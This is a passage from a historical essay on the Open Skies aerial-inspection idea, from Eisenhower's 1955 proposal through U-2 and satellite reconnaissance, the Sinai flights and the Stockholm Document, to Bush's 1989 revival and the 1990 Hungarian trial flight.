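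Suppose also that flights which find 70 per cent of the existing hidden sites have a 70 per cent chance of finding a new bomber base built in secret, and that Washington insists on at least that chance. Moscow thinks it needs 30 of its 60 hidden sites to stay hidden to be sure of retaliating after an attack, so it can accept flights that find at most half of them. No programme of flights satisfies both governments. If Moscow felt safe with 15 hidden sites, it could accept flights that find up to 75 per cent, and the two governments could agree on flights that find between 70 and 75 per cent.

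The model describes agreements that limit arms and give the host something in return for its restraint. Eisenhower's proposal did not limit any weapons or settle any dispute. The Soviet Union would have given up its secrecy for photographs of the United States that it mostly did not need, and for whatever calm the flights produced in Washington. That calm had some value, since a less frightened United States was less likely to strike first. Still, these terms make the refusal easier to understand than most, and they make the Soviet complaint about control without disarmament look like more than propaganda.

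It is harder to establish how far Soviet leaders reasoned this way, because Coe and Vaynman found few records of internal Soviet discussions. They relied partly on public statements, such as a 1959 Soviet disarmament plan that acknowledged that inspection could expose information harmful to a state's security. The American evidence is better. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union able to hide less but would also require the United States to disclose more.

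A government may also refuse inspection to hide weakness. Before the Second World War the British cabinet resisted inspection of its forces because stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the minister responsible for the navy feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman also discuss Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein feared they would help the United States to overthrow him. High-level American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons. People who said in 1955 that the Soviet Union must be refusing because it planned an attack were making the same unreliable inference.

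### A proposal too famous to bargain with

Frye supported aerial inspection, but by October 1956 he thought the proposal had become a handicap to the United States. In his account, the administration was copying its campaign for Eisenhower's 1953 proposal of an international pool of atomic material for peaceful use. Moscow was abusive about that idea at first, but it was so popular abroad that Soviet diplomats came to accept it within about three years. Washington hoped that publicity would win Soviet acceptance of Open Skies too.

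Instead, the publicity strengthened the Soviet bargaining position. Frye compared the United States to a man who tells the only dealer with a certain sports car that his marriage depends on buying it. Soviet negotiators could see that the United States had staked the president's prestige on the flights, so they demanded the lower troop ceiling in exchange. For a while Stassen would hardly discuss anything but the flights, which annoyed the British and French and gave Moscow less reason to fear world opinion.

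The comparison holds only if Moscow would have accepted inspection on some terms. If Soviet leaders believed that photographs would leave their bombers open to attack, quieter diplomacy would not have changed their minds in 1955. But the proposal's fame does seem to have kept the Americans from changing it sooner. State Department records list discussions of "test strips", small areas for trying out inspection, at National Security Council meetings in January and February 1956. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, did not hint in public until that summer that a token area would do for a start. He also stopped insisting then that inspection come before disarmament. Gromyko did not respond directly. Frye thought the same concession six months earlier would have brought the two sides very close.

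### The zone offers of 1956 to 1958

Over the next two years both sides proposed opening part of their territory.

| Date | Proposed by | Area open to aerial photography |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 1956 | Soviet Union | Europe, to a depth of 800 km on each side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces |
| 30 April 1957 | Soviet Union | A zone in Europe, plus Soviet territory east of 108° E in exchange for American territory west of 90° W |
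| 2 August 1957 | United States, Britain, France and Canada | All of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union; failing that, the Arctic, with Alaska and Kamchatka. A European zone reaching to the Urals could go with either |
| April to May 1958 | United States | The Arctic zone by itself |

Moscow made its first zone offer two weeks after Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising. The offer was a real change, since Gromyko had dismissed the flights altogether a few months before. But the zone extended only 800 kilometres east of the line through Germany, not much beyond the Polish border with the Soviet Union. Western crews could have photographed tanks in East Germany and Poland but very little of the Soviet bomber force, and Soviet crews would have seen no American territory. The zone might have given warning of an invasion of Western Europe, but not of a nuclear attack on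 the United States. Moscow also packaged the offer with the old troop ceilings and the closing of foreign bases, which Washington had already refused.

The exchange of April 1957 did include the two countries' own territory, and the areas were roughly similar in size, but this time the Americans had more to lose from formally equal terms. The American area lay west of 90° W, a line close to the Mississippi, and contained the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and the Nevada test site. The Soviet area began around Lake Baikal and left out Moscow, the Urals and most Soviet industry.

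Stassen then made the Western reply harder to prepare. On 31 May he gave the Soviet delegate in London an informal memorandum of American ideas before the allies had agreed to it, and the British and West Germans were furious. West Germany would be in the middle of any European zone, and its government feared that a zone drawn along the dividing line would make the division of Germany look permanent. The allies spent much of the summer negotiating the boundaries among themselves.

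Dulles presented the result in London on 2 August. The larger option was close to Eisenhower's original proposal, which Moscow had been refusing for two years, but with Canada added. The smaller Arctic option covered the Kola peninsula, Chukotka and Kamchatka, where American analysts in 1955 had expected a surprise attack to start. In return, Soviet crews could have photographed Alaska, northern Canada and Greenland, but not the main American bomber bases farther south. By the end of August the Western governments had made the zones part of a disarmament package that Moscow had to accept or reject as a whole. Moscow rejected it, and the disarmament subcommittee adjourned in September and never met again.

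In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council that armed American bombers were flying towards its territory across the Arctic. The United States responded by proposing the Arctic inspection zone on its own. Ten of the council's eleven members voted for it on 2 May, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Soviet diplomats objected, correctly, that the zone would expose a long stretch of their country and hardly any of the United States, and that it would not stop the flights. But it would have let each side check whether the other was massing bombers on the shortest route between them. A smaller zone required the host to reveal less, but each government still tended to propose one that covered the places it most wanted to see and left out those it most wanted to hide.

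## What changed while the proposal lay unused, 1956 to 1988

The United States began flying U-2s over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, before either side made its first zone offer. The planes photographed the Soviet interior without permission from around 70,000 feet, where Soviet air defences could not yet reach them. These flights, and the satellites that followed, removed much of Washington's reason to ask for Soviet consent. Soviet leaders took another thirty years to accept foreign inspectors on their territory and above it.

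### Photographs without permission

The U-2 changed American estimates of Soviet forces. *Aerial Reconnaissance for Verification of Arms Limitation Agreements* (Banner, Young and Hall, 1990) reports that within a year its photographs had dispelled the "bomber gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range bombers. Later flights showed that Americans had also overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. By one account, the U-2 supplied "fully ninety percent" of the hard data on Soviet military developments in this period.

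So the flights did part of what Eisenhower had hoped mutual inspection would do, because they calmed the officials who saw the pictures. But Hall notes that Eisenhower let only a handful of people know the aircraft even existed. Nobody could cite a secret photograph in Congress or a newspaper, and the flights did nothing to reassure Moscow about American bombers.

The overflights were also illegal. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention and older custom, a state has complete sovereignty over its airspace, and foreign military aircraft need its permission to enter. Banner and colleagues compare two incidents from 1960. On 1 May, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, about 1,200 miles inside the country, and a Soviet court convicted the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, of espionage. When several delegations at the UN Security Council said that the flights had violated Soviet sovereignty,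 the United States never denied it. Two months later, a Soviet fighter shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft over the Barents Sea. The United States insisted that the RB-47 had stayed outside Soviet territory, and the Soviet government sent the survivors home without charging them. Both aircraft had been gathering intelligence on the Soviet Union, but only the U-2 had needed Soviet consent, because it flew over Soviet territory.

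On 25 May 1960, after the U-2 affair had wrecked a summit in Paris, Eisenhower renewed his offer on television. He now suggested that the United Nations make the flights, with the United States supplying some of the aircraft and equipment. He showed viewers a photograph of a naval air station in San Diego, taken from more than 70,000 feet, and told them that the white lines on the aircraft parking strips were six inches wide.

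UN crews might have eased the Soviet fear that the United States would use the photographs to select targets, provided the UN did not share the photographs with American planners. Eisenhower did not say whether the UN would share them. Three weeks after the loss of a spy plane, he had little chance of persuading Moscow anyway. Dunay and colleagues conclude that the affair increased Soviet hostility to Open Skies, and that Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, was even less inclined to military openness.

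### Satellites and the treaties of 1972

Before the Geneva summit, while Rockefeller's experts at Quantico were suggesting overflights with Soviet consent, other officials were already working towards satellite overflights that would not require it. The recommendations in the Killian panel's February 1955 report on surprise attack included launching a small scientific satellite, partly, Hall explains, to establish "freedom of space", the principle that a satellite may pass over any country without asking permission. That spring Eisenhower's closest advisers decided to seek the same legal status for outer space as for the high seas. A research satellite would set the precedent, and reconnaissance satellites could follow.

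The Soviet Union set the precedent itself in October 1957, when its first satellite, Sputnik, passed over the United States several times a day and Washington did not object. In 1958 the US Air Force cancelled a publicly acknowledged reconnaissance satellite and restarted it in secret as Corona, as *The Cold War Setting* recounts. Corona returned its first photographs in August 1960, less than four months after Powers was captured. The Soviet Union soon had photographic satellites too.

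Satellites could not do everything aircraft could. In 1962 the United States relied on aircraft to find and watch the Soviet missiles in Cuba, because its satellites circled the earth from north to south and crossed the long, narrow island in moments.

The United States also used aircraft to check a Soviet promise, made in 1962, not to put offensive weapons in Cuba. In January 1978 an American satellite photographed crates coming off a Soviet freighter in Havana, and analysts thought they contained MiG-23 fighters. One version of the MiG-23 was an interceptor, and another could attack ground targets with nuclear weapons. Soviet officials said these were interceptors. Banner and colleagues report that once the aircraft were uncrated, photographs taken by an SR-71, the much faster successor to the U-2, confirmed the Soviet account. The inspection cleared the Soviet Union of suspicion, a use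 of inspection that its diplomats had rarely acknowledged in the 1950s.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each would check the other's compliance by *national technical means*, its own satellites and other remote sensors, which needed no help from the other side. Both promised not to interfere with these systems or obstruct them through deliberate concealment.

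These promises worked because the negotiators had chosen limits that satellites could check. A missile silo is a large concrete structure that takes months to build and stays where it is. The interim agreement therefore limited launchers but not stored missiles, which nobody could have counted without going indoors. The Soviet Union had accepted that foreigners would photograph its territory from above, and had even promised not to hide certain things from them, but it had still not admitted any inspectors.

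In a 1992 paper quoted by Dunay and colleagues, J. A. Hawes wrote that satellite information became "an essential element of bipolar stability", much as Open Skies information could have earlier. That is probably true of the superpowers, but their allies and the neutral countries had no reconnaissance satellites and depended on whatever the Americans or Soviets chose to show them. A Dutch or Polish general who doubted a superpower's count of tanks had no photographs of his own to check it against.

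Before satellites, overflights provided information for both intelligence and confidence-building (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Satellites took over most of the intelligence work, but they were less useful for building confidence because the superpowers kept most of the pictures secret and most of Europe had no part in taking them.

Many more countries could afford aircraft than satellites. The Canadian government estimated in 1989 that the aircraft needed for Open Skies flights over Central Europe would cost one twentieth as much as equivalent satellites. Canada was campaigning for Open Skies by then, so its estimate may be biased, but the difference was certainly large. Satellites had therefore weakened the case for overflights between the two superpowers, but the case remained good for other countries.

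### Flights over Sinai

Egypt and Israel accepted regular aerial inspection in the 1970s. After their war of October 1973 they agreed to separate their armies in the Sinai desert, and each wanted proof that the other was keeping to the agreed lines. The United States flew the missions, reportedly with the SR-71.

| Period | Who flew | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| From January 1974 | United States | Regular flights to monitor both armies. UN peacekeepers saw photographs only if Egypt or Israel produced them to support a complaint |
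| From September 1975 | United States; Egypt and Israel separately | Several American flights a month, and more on request. UN peacekeepers had equal access to the results. Egypt and Israel could also fly their own reconnaissance aircraft up to the middle of the buffer zone, on an agreed schedule |
| 1979 to April 1982 | United States | High flights as before, and low flights at about 250 to 300 metres in the two days before a scheduled ground inspection |
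| From April 1982 | Multinational Force and Observers, a peacekeeping body | Flights cleared in advance with the country concerned |

The 1975 change gave the peacekeepers photographs to work from, and Banner and colleagues report that this made ground inspections much more accurate. Frye had wanted this combination of aircraft and inspectors in 1956.

Aerial inspection was easier in Sinai than it would have been in the Soviet Union. Much of Sinai is open desert, where a tank is hard to hide, and the agreements limited which forces could be where, so the crews had definite limits to check. Most importantly, a third country, the United States, flew the aircraft. This was closer to Eisenhower's 1960 suggestion of using UN crews than to his original plan. Egypt and Israel could both accept American aircraft, but no outside power in the 1970s had the reconnaissance aircraft to do the same for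 the United States and the Soviet Union, or the trust of both.

### The French proposal and the Vienna figure

In 1978 France proposed an "aerial or satellite surveillance system" to make Europe more stable. Dunay and colleagues say that this was the only time anyone raised aerial monitoring during the Brezhnev years, and the only proposal for multilateral aerial surveillance before the mid-1980s. The satellite version would have required the superpowers to share far more of their images with other governments, or to put satellite monitoring under some international arrangement. Other governments took up neither version.

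The same year, France made another, more successful proposal for a conference of all 35 states that had signed the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe. They would first negotiate confidence-building measures from the Atlantic to the Urals, then reduce conventional forces. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, a history based mainly on British, French and American archives, traces the Stockholm conference of 1984 to this plan. That conference brought aerial inspection into a European agreement, though France had not designed its plan for that purpose.

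Negotiators may also have considered aerial inspection in Vienna, where NATO and the Warsaw Pact had been discussing cuts to their armies in Central Europe since 1973. According to a footnote by Dunay and colleagues, participants in 1984–85 thought 30 centimetres an adequate limit on the *ground resolution* of cameras for aerial inspections. Ground resolution is the smallest distance on the ground at which a sensor can tell two objects apart. At 30 centimetres, photographs taken in overlapping pairs let inspectors count tanks and identify the types of military vehicle parked in a depot, but they reveal little about how the vehicles work.

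The same number later appeared in the Treaty on Open Skies, but the evidence that it came from the Vienna talks is weak. The footnote rests on a private communication from a lieutenant colonel in Stockholm, and Sweden was not a party to those talks. Even if he was right, negotiators in 1992 could have arrived at the figure independently, since anyone who wants to recognise vehicles but not study them in detail will choose a number in that range.

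### The Soviet reversal at Stockholm

The Stockholm conference opened on 17 January 1984. Two months earlier, Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe because NATO was about to deploy new ones. The other East–West arms talks had stopped as well, so for a while Stockholm was the only forum left.

NATO wanted governments to announce large exercises in advance, invite observers and accept inspection. An army preparing to attack might claim to be on manoeuvres, so inspectors would check whether the exercise matched its announcement. American delegates suggested flying over the whole exercise area in transport aircraft that could use short runways. They thought this "could be the optimum method of checking compliance". A Soviet delegate, Tatarnikov, replied that such measures were "a legalized means of collecting intelligence data", almost the same objection the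 Soviets had made at Geneva nearly thirty years earlier.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, but the Soviet position on inspection did not change for more than a year. On 26 June 1986 he invited Oleg Grinevsky, his ambassador at the Stockholm talks, to a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, which ambassadors did not normally attend. Kosaka describes how Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky in favour of on-site inspection, against Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. In late August, about 20 days before the talks were officially due to close, Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm and announced that the Soviet Union would accept inspection on the ground and from the air.

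Outsiders learned only much later how strongly he had opposed it. Sending him was shrewd, because an announcement by the country's most senior officer signaled to foreign governments and Soviet generals that the army would comply.

Dunay and colleagues find it hard to identify the exact sources of the change, but they think the most likely explanation is that Gorbachev won a struggle within the leadership. Kosaka's account of the June meeting supports this explanation. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West so that he could reform his country, and he thought political agreements would protect it better than preparing for a war that would probably never come.

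Western pressure explains less of Gorbachev's decision to accept on-site inspection, because he accepted more than Britain and West Germany were asking for. The United States insisted on inspection, but in June and July 1986 these two allies put together a compromise package that would have strengthened the rules for inviting observers to exercises instead of requiring on-site inspection.

Satellites may have made it easier for him, because inspections reveal less when the other side already knows most of what inspectors would find. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if satellites had already shown American planners 90 of the 100 Soviet sites, the same flights would have exposed only 7 more instead of 42. By the 1980s the Soviet Union also relied on missiles in hardened silos and submarines for retaliation, so the location of its airfields mattered less than in 1955.

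This can only be part of the explanation, because Soviet delegates kept refusing inspection for a quarter of a century after the first satellite photographs. Inspection had become less dangerous long before anyone with the power to change Soviet policy wanted to change it.

### Whose aircraft, and how many inspections

After Akhromeyev conceded the principle, the conference had about three weeks to settle the rules. The Warsaw Pact wanted to cap the number of inspections each country had to accept, which the negotiators called a passive quota. NATO wanted an active quota, a cap on the number each country could request. NATO had sixteen members and the Warsaw Pact seven, so with a limit of three a year, a passive quota would require the Pact to accept at most 21 inspections, while an active quota would let NATO members request 48. The two sides agreed on a passive quota of three a year, though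 the Soviet side would have preferred fewer.

The choice of aircraft caused more trouble. Soviet negotiators insisted that the host supply the aircraft and crew, because a foreign aircraft might carry hidden equipment and spy on places unrelated to the exercise. NATO countries wanted inspectors to use their own aircraft. The neutral countries offered theirs as a compromise, but the Soviet Union rejected that too.

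West Germany resolved the impasse with deliberately vague wording, under which the two governments concerned would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement". The Stockholm Document did not specify what would happen if they failed to agree, so a host could obstruct an aerial inspection by refusing to agree on an aircraft. The vagueness was probably worth accepting in September 1986, with the conference about to end, but it left the hardest question, the choice of aircraft, to later negotiators.

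The rules on board were clearer. The inspectors directed the crew through a host-country representative, and one of them could check the navigation instruments and charts to determine the aircraft's position. They could bring binoculars and ordinary cameras, but Banner and colleagues point out that the document did not provide for aerial cameras or other reconnaissance sensors. An inspector at a window could estimate the size of an exercise but could not produce the detailed, continuous record that Eisenhower had wanted.

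The Stockholm Document, which the 35 states adopted that month, applied from the Atlantic to the Urals, so it covered the western Soviet Union but not Siberia or North America. Gorbachev opened Soviet territory without getting the access to the United States that Eisenhower had offered in return, although he did get access to American forces on exercise in Western Europe.

Governments made few inspections under the Stockholm rules, and very few of those were from the air. Dunay and colleagues hesitate to describe inspection as an established practice before the Cold War ended. They value the rules more as evidence of what each government would accept, which later negotiators could use as a starting point.

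### Inspectors in both countries

Soviet inspectors reached the United States under a different agreement, the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Reagan signed in December 1987. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country sent teams to count the other's missiles at listed sites and watch them being destroyed. Each also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

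Kosaka argues that the Stockholm agreement paved the way for the INF Treaty's inspections. The order of events fits, but Gorbachev's change of mind in 1986 could explain both agreements without one having caused the other. The INF Treaty went further than Stockholm by giving Soviet inspectors access to American soil for the first time. But they worked on the ground and could visit only a few places in the United States, so American officials still had no experience of letting Soviet observers fly over the country at large.

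The Soviet Union continued to move toward accepting aerial inspection. In March 1989, as new talks on conventional forces opened in Vienna, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered aerial as well as ground inspection. At parallel talks on confidence-building, the Warsaw Pact's opening proposal included aerial surveys and observation from helicopters. These offers came two months before Bush revived Open Skies, so he had good reason to think that Moscow would listen.

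### Who worked on the idea

Hardly anyone seems to have worked on mutual overflights between 1960 and the mid-1980s. The histories by Dunay and colleagues and by Banner and colleagues mention no attempt to settle how many flights the United States and the Soviet Union should accept from each other, or what cameras the aircraft should carry. Staff papers on these questions may exist in closed archives. Engineers improved cameras and aircraft throughout the period, but they did so for reconnaissance without consent, which needs no rules about notice or escorts.

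The practical knowledge came mostly from Sinai and took some years to reach people who worked on arms control. In 1985, while the Stockholm conference was in session, the Swedish National Defence Research Institute held a symposium in the same city on verifying disarmament in Europe. Its proceedings include a paper on Sinai by Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who had commanded the UN force there. In 1987 Canada's Department of External Affairs published Brian Mandell's study of the lessons from Sinai for verification.

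Canada had a small verification research unit in that department, under Colonel Ron Cleminson. It paid for the study by Banner and colleagues, which the UN's disarmament research institute had conceived and begun before Bush's speech of May 1989. The study explains how to photograph the ground with film, infrared sensors and radar, how to interpret the results, and how to maintain an aircraft and operate it in a foreign country. It is a technical introduction and does not propose the terms of an agreement. The institute published it in 1990, when treaty negotiations had already begun.

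## The revival of 1989

President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and spent his first months working out a policy towards Gorbachev. The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989* quotes him telling Congress on 9 February that the government should understand the changes in the Soviet Union, review its policies and "then proceed with caution". Gorbachev, who had announced a 10 per cent cut in the Soviet armed forces the previous December, kept making offers. On 11 May he told James Baker, the American Secretary of State, that he would remove 500 nuclear warheads from Eastern Europe. Bush was due to give his first major speech on the Soviet Union the next day.

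### Who suggested it

The new administration had ordered the National Security Council staff to review the available ideas for arms control and confidence-building. Dunay and colleagues report that Open Skies was among them. Part of its appeal was that it was an American idea. Gorbachev would also have found it hard to refuse while advocating *glasnost*, or openness, and he had already accepted aerial inspection at Stockholm.

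John Noble, who then ran the arms control bureau of Canada's foreign ministry, gives his own government more of the credit in *Canada’s Role in German Unification* (Noble, 2020). By his account, Bush visited Ottawa in February 1989 and asked for advice on East–West relations. Noble's verification unit and colleagues from the defence ministry immediately began looking for something Canada could suggest, concentrating on overflights by unarmed military aircraft from both alliances. In early April Noble tried the idea on officials at the State Department, the National Security Council and the Pentagon, and found it "like pushing on an open door". Prime Minister Brian Mulroney put it to Bush in Washington in early May, adding that if Bush did not propose it, Gorbachev might.

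Noble was speaking at an anniversary event about a success he had helped bring about, so his account may slightly overstate Canada's role. The open door also suggests that some of the Americans he met were already thinking along the same lines. Probably the idea was on an American list and Canadian lobbying helped get it into a presidential speech.

Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, opposed reviving Open Skies. In a memoir he wrote with Bush, which Noble quotes, he recalled that the proposal "smacked of gimmickry". He thought satellites already did the job. The idea's age had helped it onto the list, but Scowcroft felt that going back 30 years for an idea would suggest that the administration could not think of a new one. He admitted that he lost the argument because he had nothing better to offer. Bush agreed that the idea was "old hat" but thought the United States could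 not lose by it, since Gorbachev would find it awkward to refuse in public.

### Mulroney's case for the allies

The Americans first thought of the flights as an arrangement with the Soviet Union alone, as Eisenhower had. According to both Dunay and colleagues and an official American history, *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), the Canadians persuaded Bush to include the allies on both sides.

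Scowcroft's objection about satellites was sound if only the superpowers took part, but their allies had no such satellites. A wider scheme would also give the smaller members of the Warsaw Pact some independence. Hungary, for example, would sign for itself and decide which foreign aircraft to admit.

Joe Clark, Canada's minister for external affairs, argued that aircraft would be useful even to countries that had satellites. Cloud can block a photographic satellite's view, but an aircraft can fly below the cloud. Satellites also follow fixed orbits, so an army can work out when one will pass overhead. Clark also pointed out that governments had accepted satellites because they could not stop them. A government that let in a foreign aircraft would be doing so by choice, and its neighbours could learn something from that choice before they saw any photographs.

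### The speech of 12 May

At Texas A&M University on 12 May, Bush suggested exploring Eisenhower's proposal again "on a broader, more intrusive and radical basis". Unarmed aircraft would fly over the countries of both alliances. He asked interested governments to meet soon and work out the operational details, separately from other arms control negotiations.

Bush kept the core of the 1955 proposal, mutual observation from the air with the host's consent, but dropped the exchange of blueprints and added the allies. He presented the flights as a complement to satellites, which did not exist when Eisenhower spoke. Eisenhower had wanted to start flying at once, whereas Bush asked only for a meeting. Because Open Skies was negotiated separately from the Vienna talks on conventional forces, a dispute over tanks in Vienna did not have to hold up the flights. The separation also meant that the flights,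 as in 1955, would not be tied to any particular limit on weapons.

Bush's stated aim was to test Gorbachev. He said Soviet willingness to accept the idea would "reveal their commitment to change". Clear and Block add a political motive: Bush wanted to regain the initiative from Gorbachev, whose proposals had been overshadowing his own. The offer was a stronger test than in 1955. Khrushchev had never claimed to be opening up his country, but Gorbachev had made openness his slogan and would contradict himself by refusing.

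But nobody had decided what would count as passing the test. Dunay and colleagues observe that the aim was too vague to settle what flights were needed to build confidence, what the crews should look for, or which Soviet concessions would be compatible with *glasnost*. If Gorbachev had agreed to the flights but closed a third of his country to them, or allowed only two a year, Bush would have had no standard for judging whether he had passed.

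Noble recalls, with slight exaggeration, that the American press hardly noticed the proposal, so Clark wrote an article for the *New York Times* to keep it alive. One newspaper did run a story the same day under the headline *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Calls for Soviet Openness* (1989), published the next day, mentioned "unarmed spy planes" in its first sentence. But the reporters did not take the idea very seriously as arms control, and wrote that Bush had no new proposals in that field. Scowcroft and a senior Pentagon official had told them that the flights would be primarily symbolic.

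### What was ready

Dunay and colleagues find that the American plan hardly went beyond what Bush had said in his speech, and that Washington had not briefed its NATO allies beforehand, with the obvious exception of Canada. The White House admitted that it had not explored the idea in detail with the allies, while Scowcroft indicated that the administration had already presented it to the Soviet Union.

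NATO's leaders, meeting in Brussels on 29 and 30 May, called the proposal an important initiative and promised it "careful study and wide-ranging consultations". Noble remembers a unanimous endorsement, but Dunay and colleagues see annoyance at the lack of consultation. Both may be right, because governments could have liked the proposal and still resented being surprised by it.

Noble left Brussels almost at once to brief officials in Budapest, Prague, Warsaw and Moscow. The Hungarians were enthusiastic and wanted to take part to show their independence from Moscow. The Soviet officials were the most sceptical and wondered why Canadians were briefing them on an American proposal. Noble says his team had factual answers to all their questions. If so, Canada's staff work since February had already left it better prepared than the United States, which had made the proposal.

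Canada had other work to draw on. Science for Peace's *Technologies for Peace* reports that Clark told the UN General Assembly in September that his government had completed a comprehensive study of aerial surveillance for peacekeeping in April, a month before Bush spoke. Canada also commissioned technical background papers, including the study by Banner and colleagues, for all the governments that would negotiate. These papers gave small delegations some of the expertise that the superpowers had gained from decades of spying.

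### One flight a week

American officials now had to consider the flights from the perspective of the country being overflown. The administration wanted the other side to be as open as possible while minimizing the damage to its own secrets.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies tried to estimate how much observation the United States could tolerate. They cautiously concluded that one Warsaw Pact flight a week would not pose an unacceptable risk to sensitive programmes and installations, provided the country had enough notice. By August the administration had settled on a scheme that fell some way short of "radical". Dunay and colleagues call it moderately intrusive.

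In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, this upper limit was an American security requirement. Nobody seems to have worked out such a limit before Eisenhower spoke. The condition about notice may have mattered as much as the number of flights, because technicians who know an aircraft is coming can hide a secret prototype in a hangar.

### The French objection

Gorbachev agreed in late September to negotiate. Mulroney offered Ottawa as the venue, and Baker and Shevardnadze promised to attend. Dunay and colleagues think the superpowers were closer to each other than to their own allies. The Soviet Union wanted the two alliances to negotiate as blocs because that would shore up its position in the Warsaw Pact. The United States did not want to challenge Moscow unnecessarily, and the two governments were used to dealing with each other.

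France, which had objected to bloc-to-bloc arms control since the early 1970s, wanted each state to take part individually. French officials argued that the Pact's westward-leaning members might be "more interested in overflying the Soviet Union than Western Europe". France also wanted to admit the neutral and non-aligned countries, but the United States was reluctant.

The French argument was strong even before the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November. An arrangement between blocs is based on the assumption that Poland worries about West Germany and never about the Soviet troops stationed in Poland. But the American approach had a practical advantage in the autumn of 1989, since the Soviet Union was more willing to accept it and nobody knew how quickly the Pact would collapse.

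### The Basic Elements

A NATO drafting group began work in late August, and the alliance's foreign ministers approved its paper, "Open Skies Basic Elements" (NATO, 1989), in mid-December. The paper supplied most of the details that Bush had left out.

| Question | Bush, 12 May 1989 | NATO, December 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Both alliances | Both alliances at first; other European states might join later |
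| Closed areas | Not stated | None, except airspace publicly closed to other aircraft for safety reasons |
| Number of flights | "Regular" | Quotas based on a country's size: several flights a month over the larger countries, at least one a quarter over every country |
| Aircraft | Unarmed | Unarmed, flown by the observing side, with monitors from the host country on board |
| Sensors | Not stated | A wide variety, but nothing that collects radio and other signals |
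| Notice | Not stated | 16 hours before arrival, then a 24-hour wait after the crew files its flight plan |
| Use of the results | Not stated | Members of each alliance decide among themselves how to share them |

The crew had up to six hours after landing to file the flight plan, so a flight could normally start 40 to 46 hours after the first notice. The host would know the exact route for the last 24 of those hours, which is long enough to drive tanks into sheds but not to hide a new runway.

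During the 24-hour wait, the host's technicians could search the aircraft, without damaging it, for forbidden equipment. This partly addressed the fear of hidden sensors that Soviet negotiators had expressed at Stockholm. But NATO did not offer to let the host supply the aircraft, as the negotiators had requested there.

France got some of what it wanted. Each country would have its own quota and could fly alone, and NATO left open the possibility of neutral countries taking part. The American view prevailed on the main point. The totals for the two alliances would be roughly equal, and no country could fly over a member of its own alliance. France had objected to this restriction, under which a Polish crew could inspect Belgium but not the Soviet Union.

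Noble calls the text a Canadian draft and credits it to Ralph Lysyshyn, director of the foreign ministry's arms control division, and his staff. A Los Angeles Times report from the time, *NATO OKs Open Skies Plan*, describes it as an American proposal. The Canadians may well have done much of the writing while the Americans pressed for the terms that mattered most to them. According to Wallner's *Das Open Skies Regime*, it was above all the United States that wanted to fly almost unhindered with its superior sensors, without sharing either the sensors or the data outside the alliance.

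Sixteen governments now had a detailed common position, which the West had never had at this stage in the 1950s. According to Dunay and colleagues, the governments had found it so hard to agree that they were afterwards unwilling to change the position much. They had settled the terms without the Soviet Union, and had designed them for two alliances just as one was breaking up.

### Over Hungary

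Canadian officials took the principles to Eastern Europe in December. Hungary agreed to let a Canadian military aircraft make a trial flight before the conference opened, and Czechoslovakia agreed to let the aircraft cross its airspace on the way. In Moscow, Soviet officials still worried that the scheme would hurt them more than it helped. Noble was at lunch with them when the ambassador's wife brought news that Nicolae Ceausescu, the Romanian dictator, had fallen from power.

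At 9:16 a.m. on 6 January 1990, a Canadian C-130 transport took off from Ferihegy airport near Budapest. The Christian Science Monitor's *`Open Skies' Inspection Takes Off* describes a three-hour flight in a large, misshapen figure of eight, at 1,500 to 4,900 metres. Winkler, Krasznai and Banner's *Aerial Photography, Photogrammetry and Microwave Remote sensing Instruments in the Verification Activities* reports that the route covered Soviet as well as Hungarian military sites. The crew brought no sensors and, according to a Canadian diplomat, simply looked out of the window.

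The organisers considered the test a complete success because it showed that two governments from opposite alliances could arrange such a flight quickly and safely. It also mattered politically because Hungary had let a NATO crew observe Soviet bases from the air. But it was an easy test. Hungary wanted the flight to succeed, and the crew had no cameras and only looked out of the window, so the two sides had no film to share and no sensors to argue about. The flight could not show how sharp a photograph had to be to identify a tank, or whether a suspicious host could confirm that an aircraft full of electronics carried nothing forbidden.

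Canada and Hungary agreed that a return flight would take place once the negotiations had made significant progress. In *Opening the Sky*, a preview of the Ottawa conference for *Peace Magazine*, Spencer (1990) expected it within a few weeks. The Hungarians flew over Canada in January 1992.

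## How the treaty was negotiated, 1990 to 1992

Foreign ministers from the sixteen NATO countries and the seven in the Warsaw Pact opened the Open Skies conference in Ottawa on 12 February 1990 and spent much of their time discussing Germany. Stepanov-Mamaladze, who was with the Soviet delegation, wrote in his diary that "everybody talked about Germany" while he and his colleagues talked about open skies. The ministers agreed on how to negotiate German reunification and left their officials to work out how the flights would operate.

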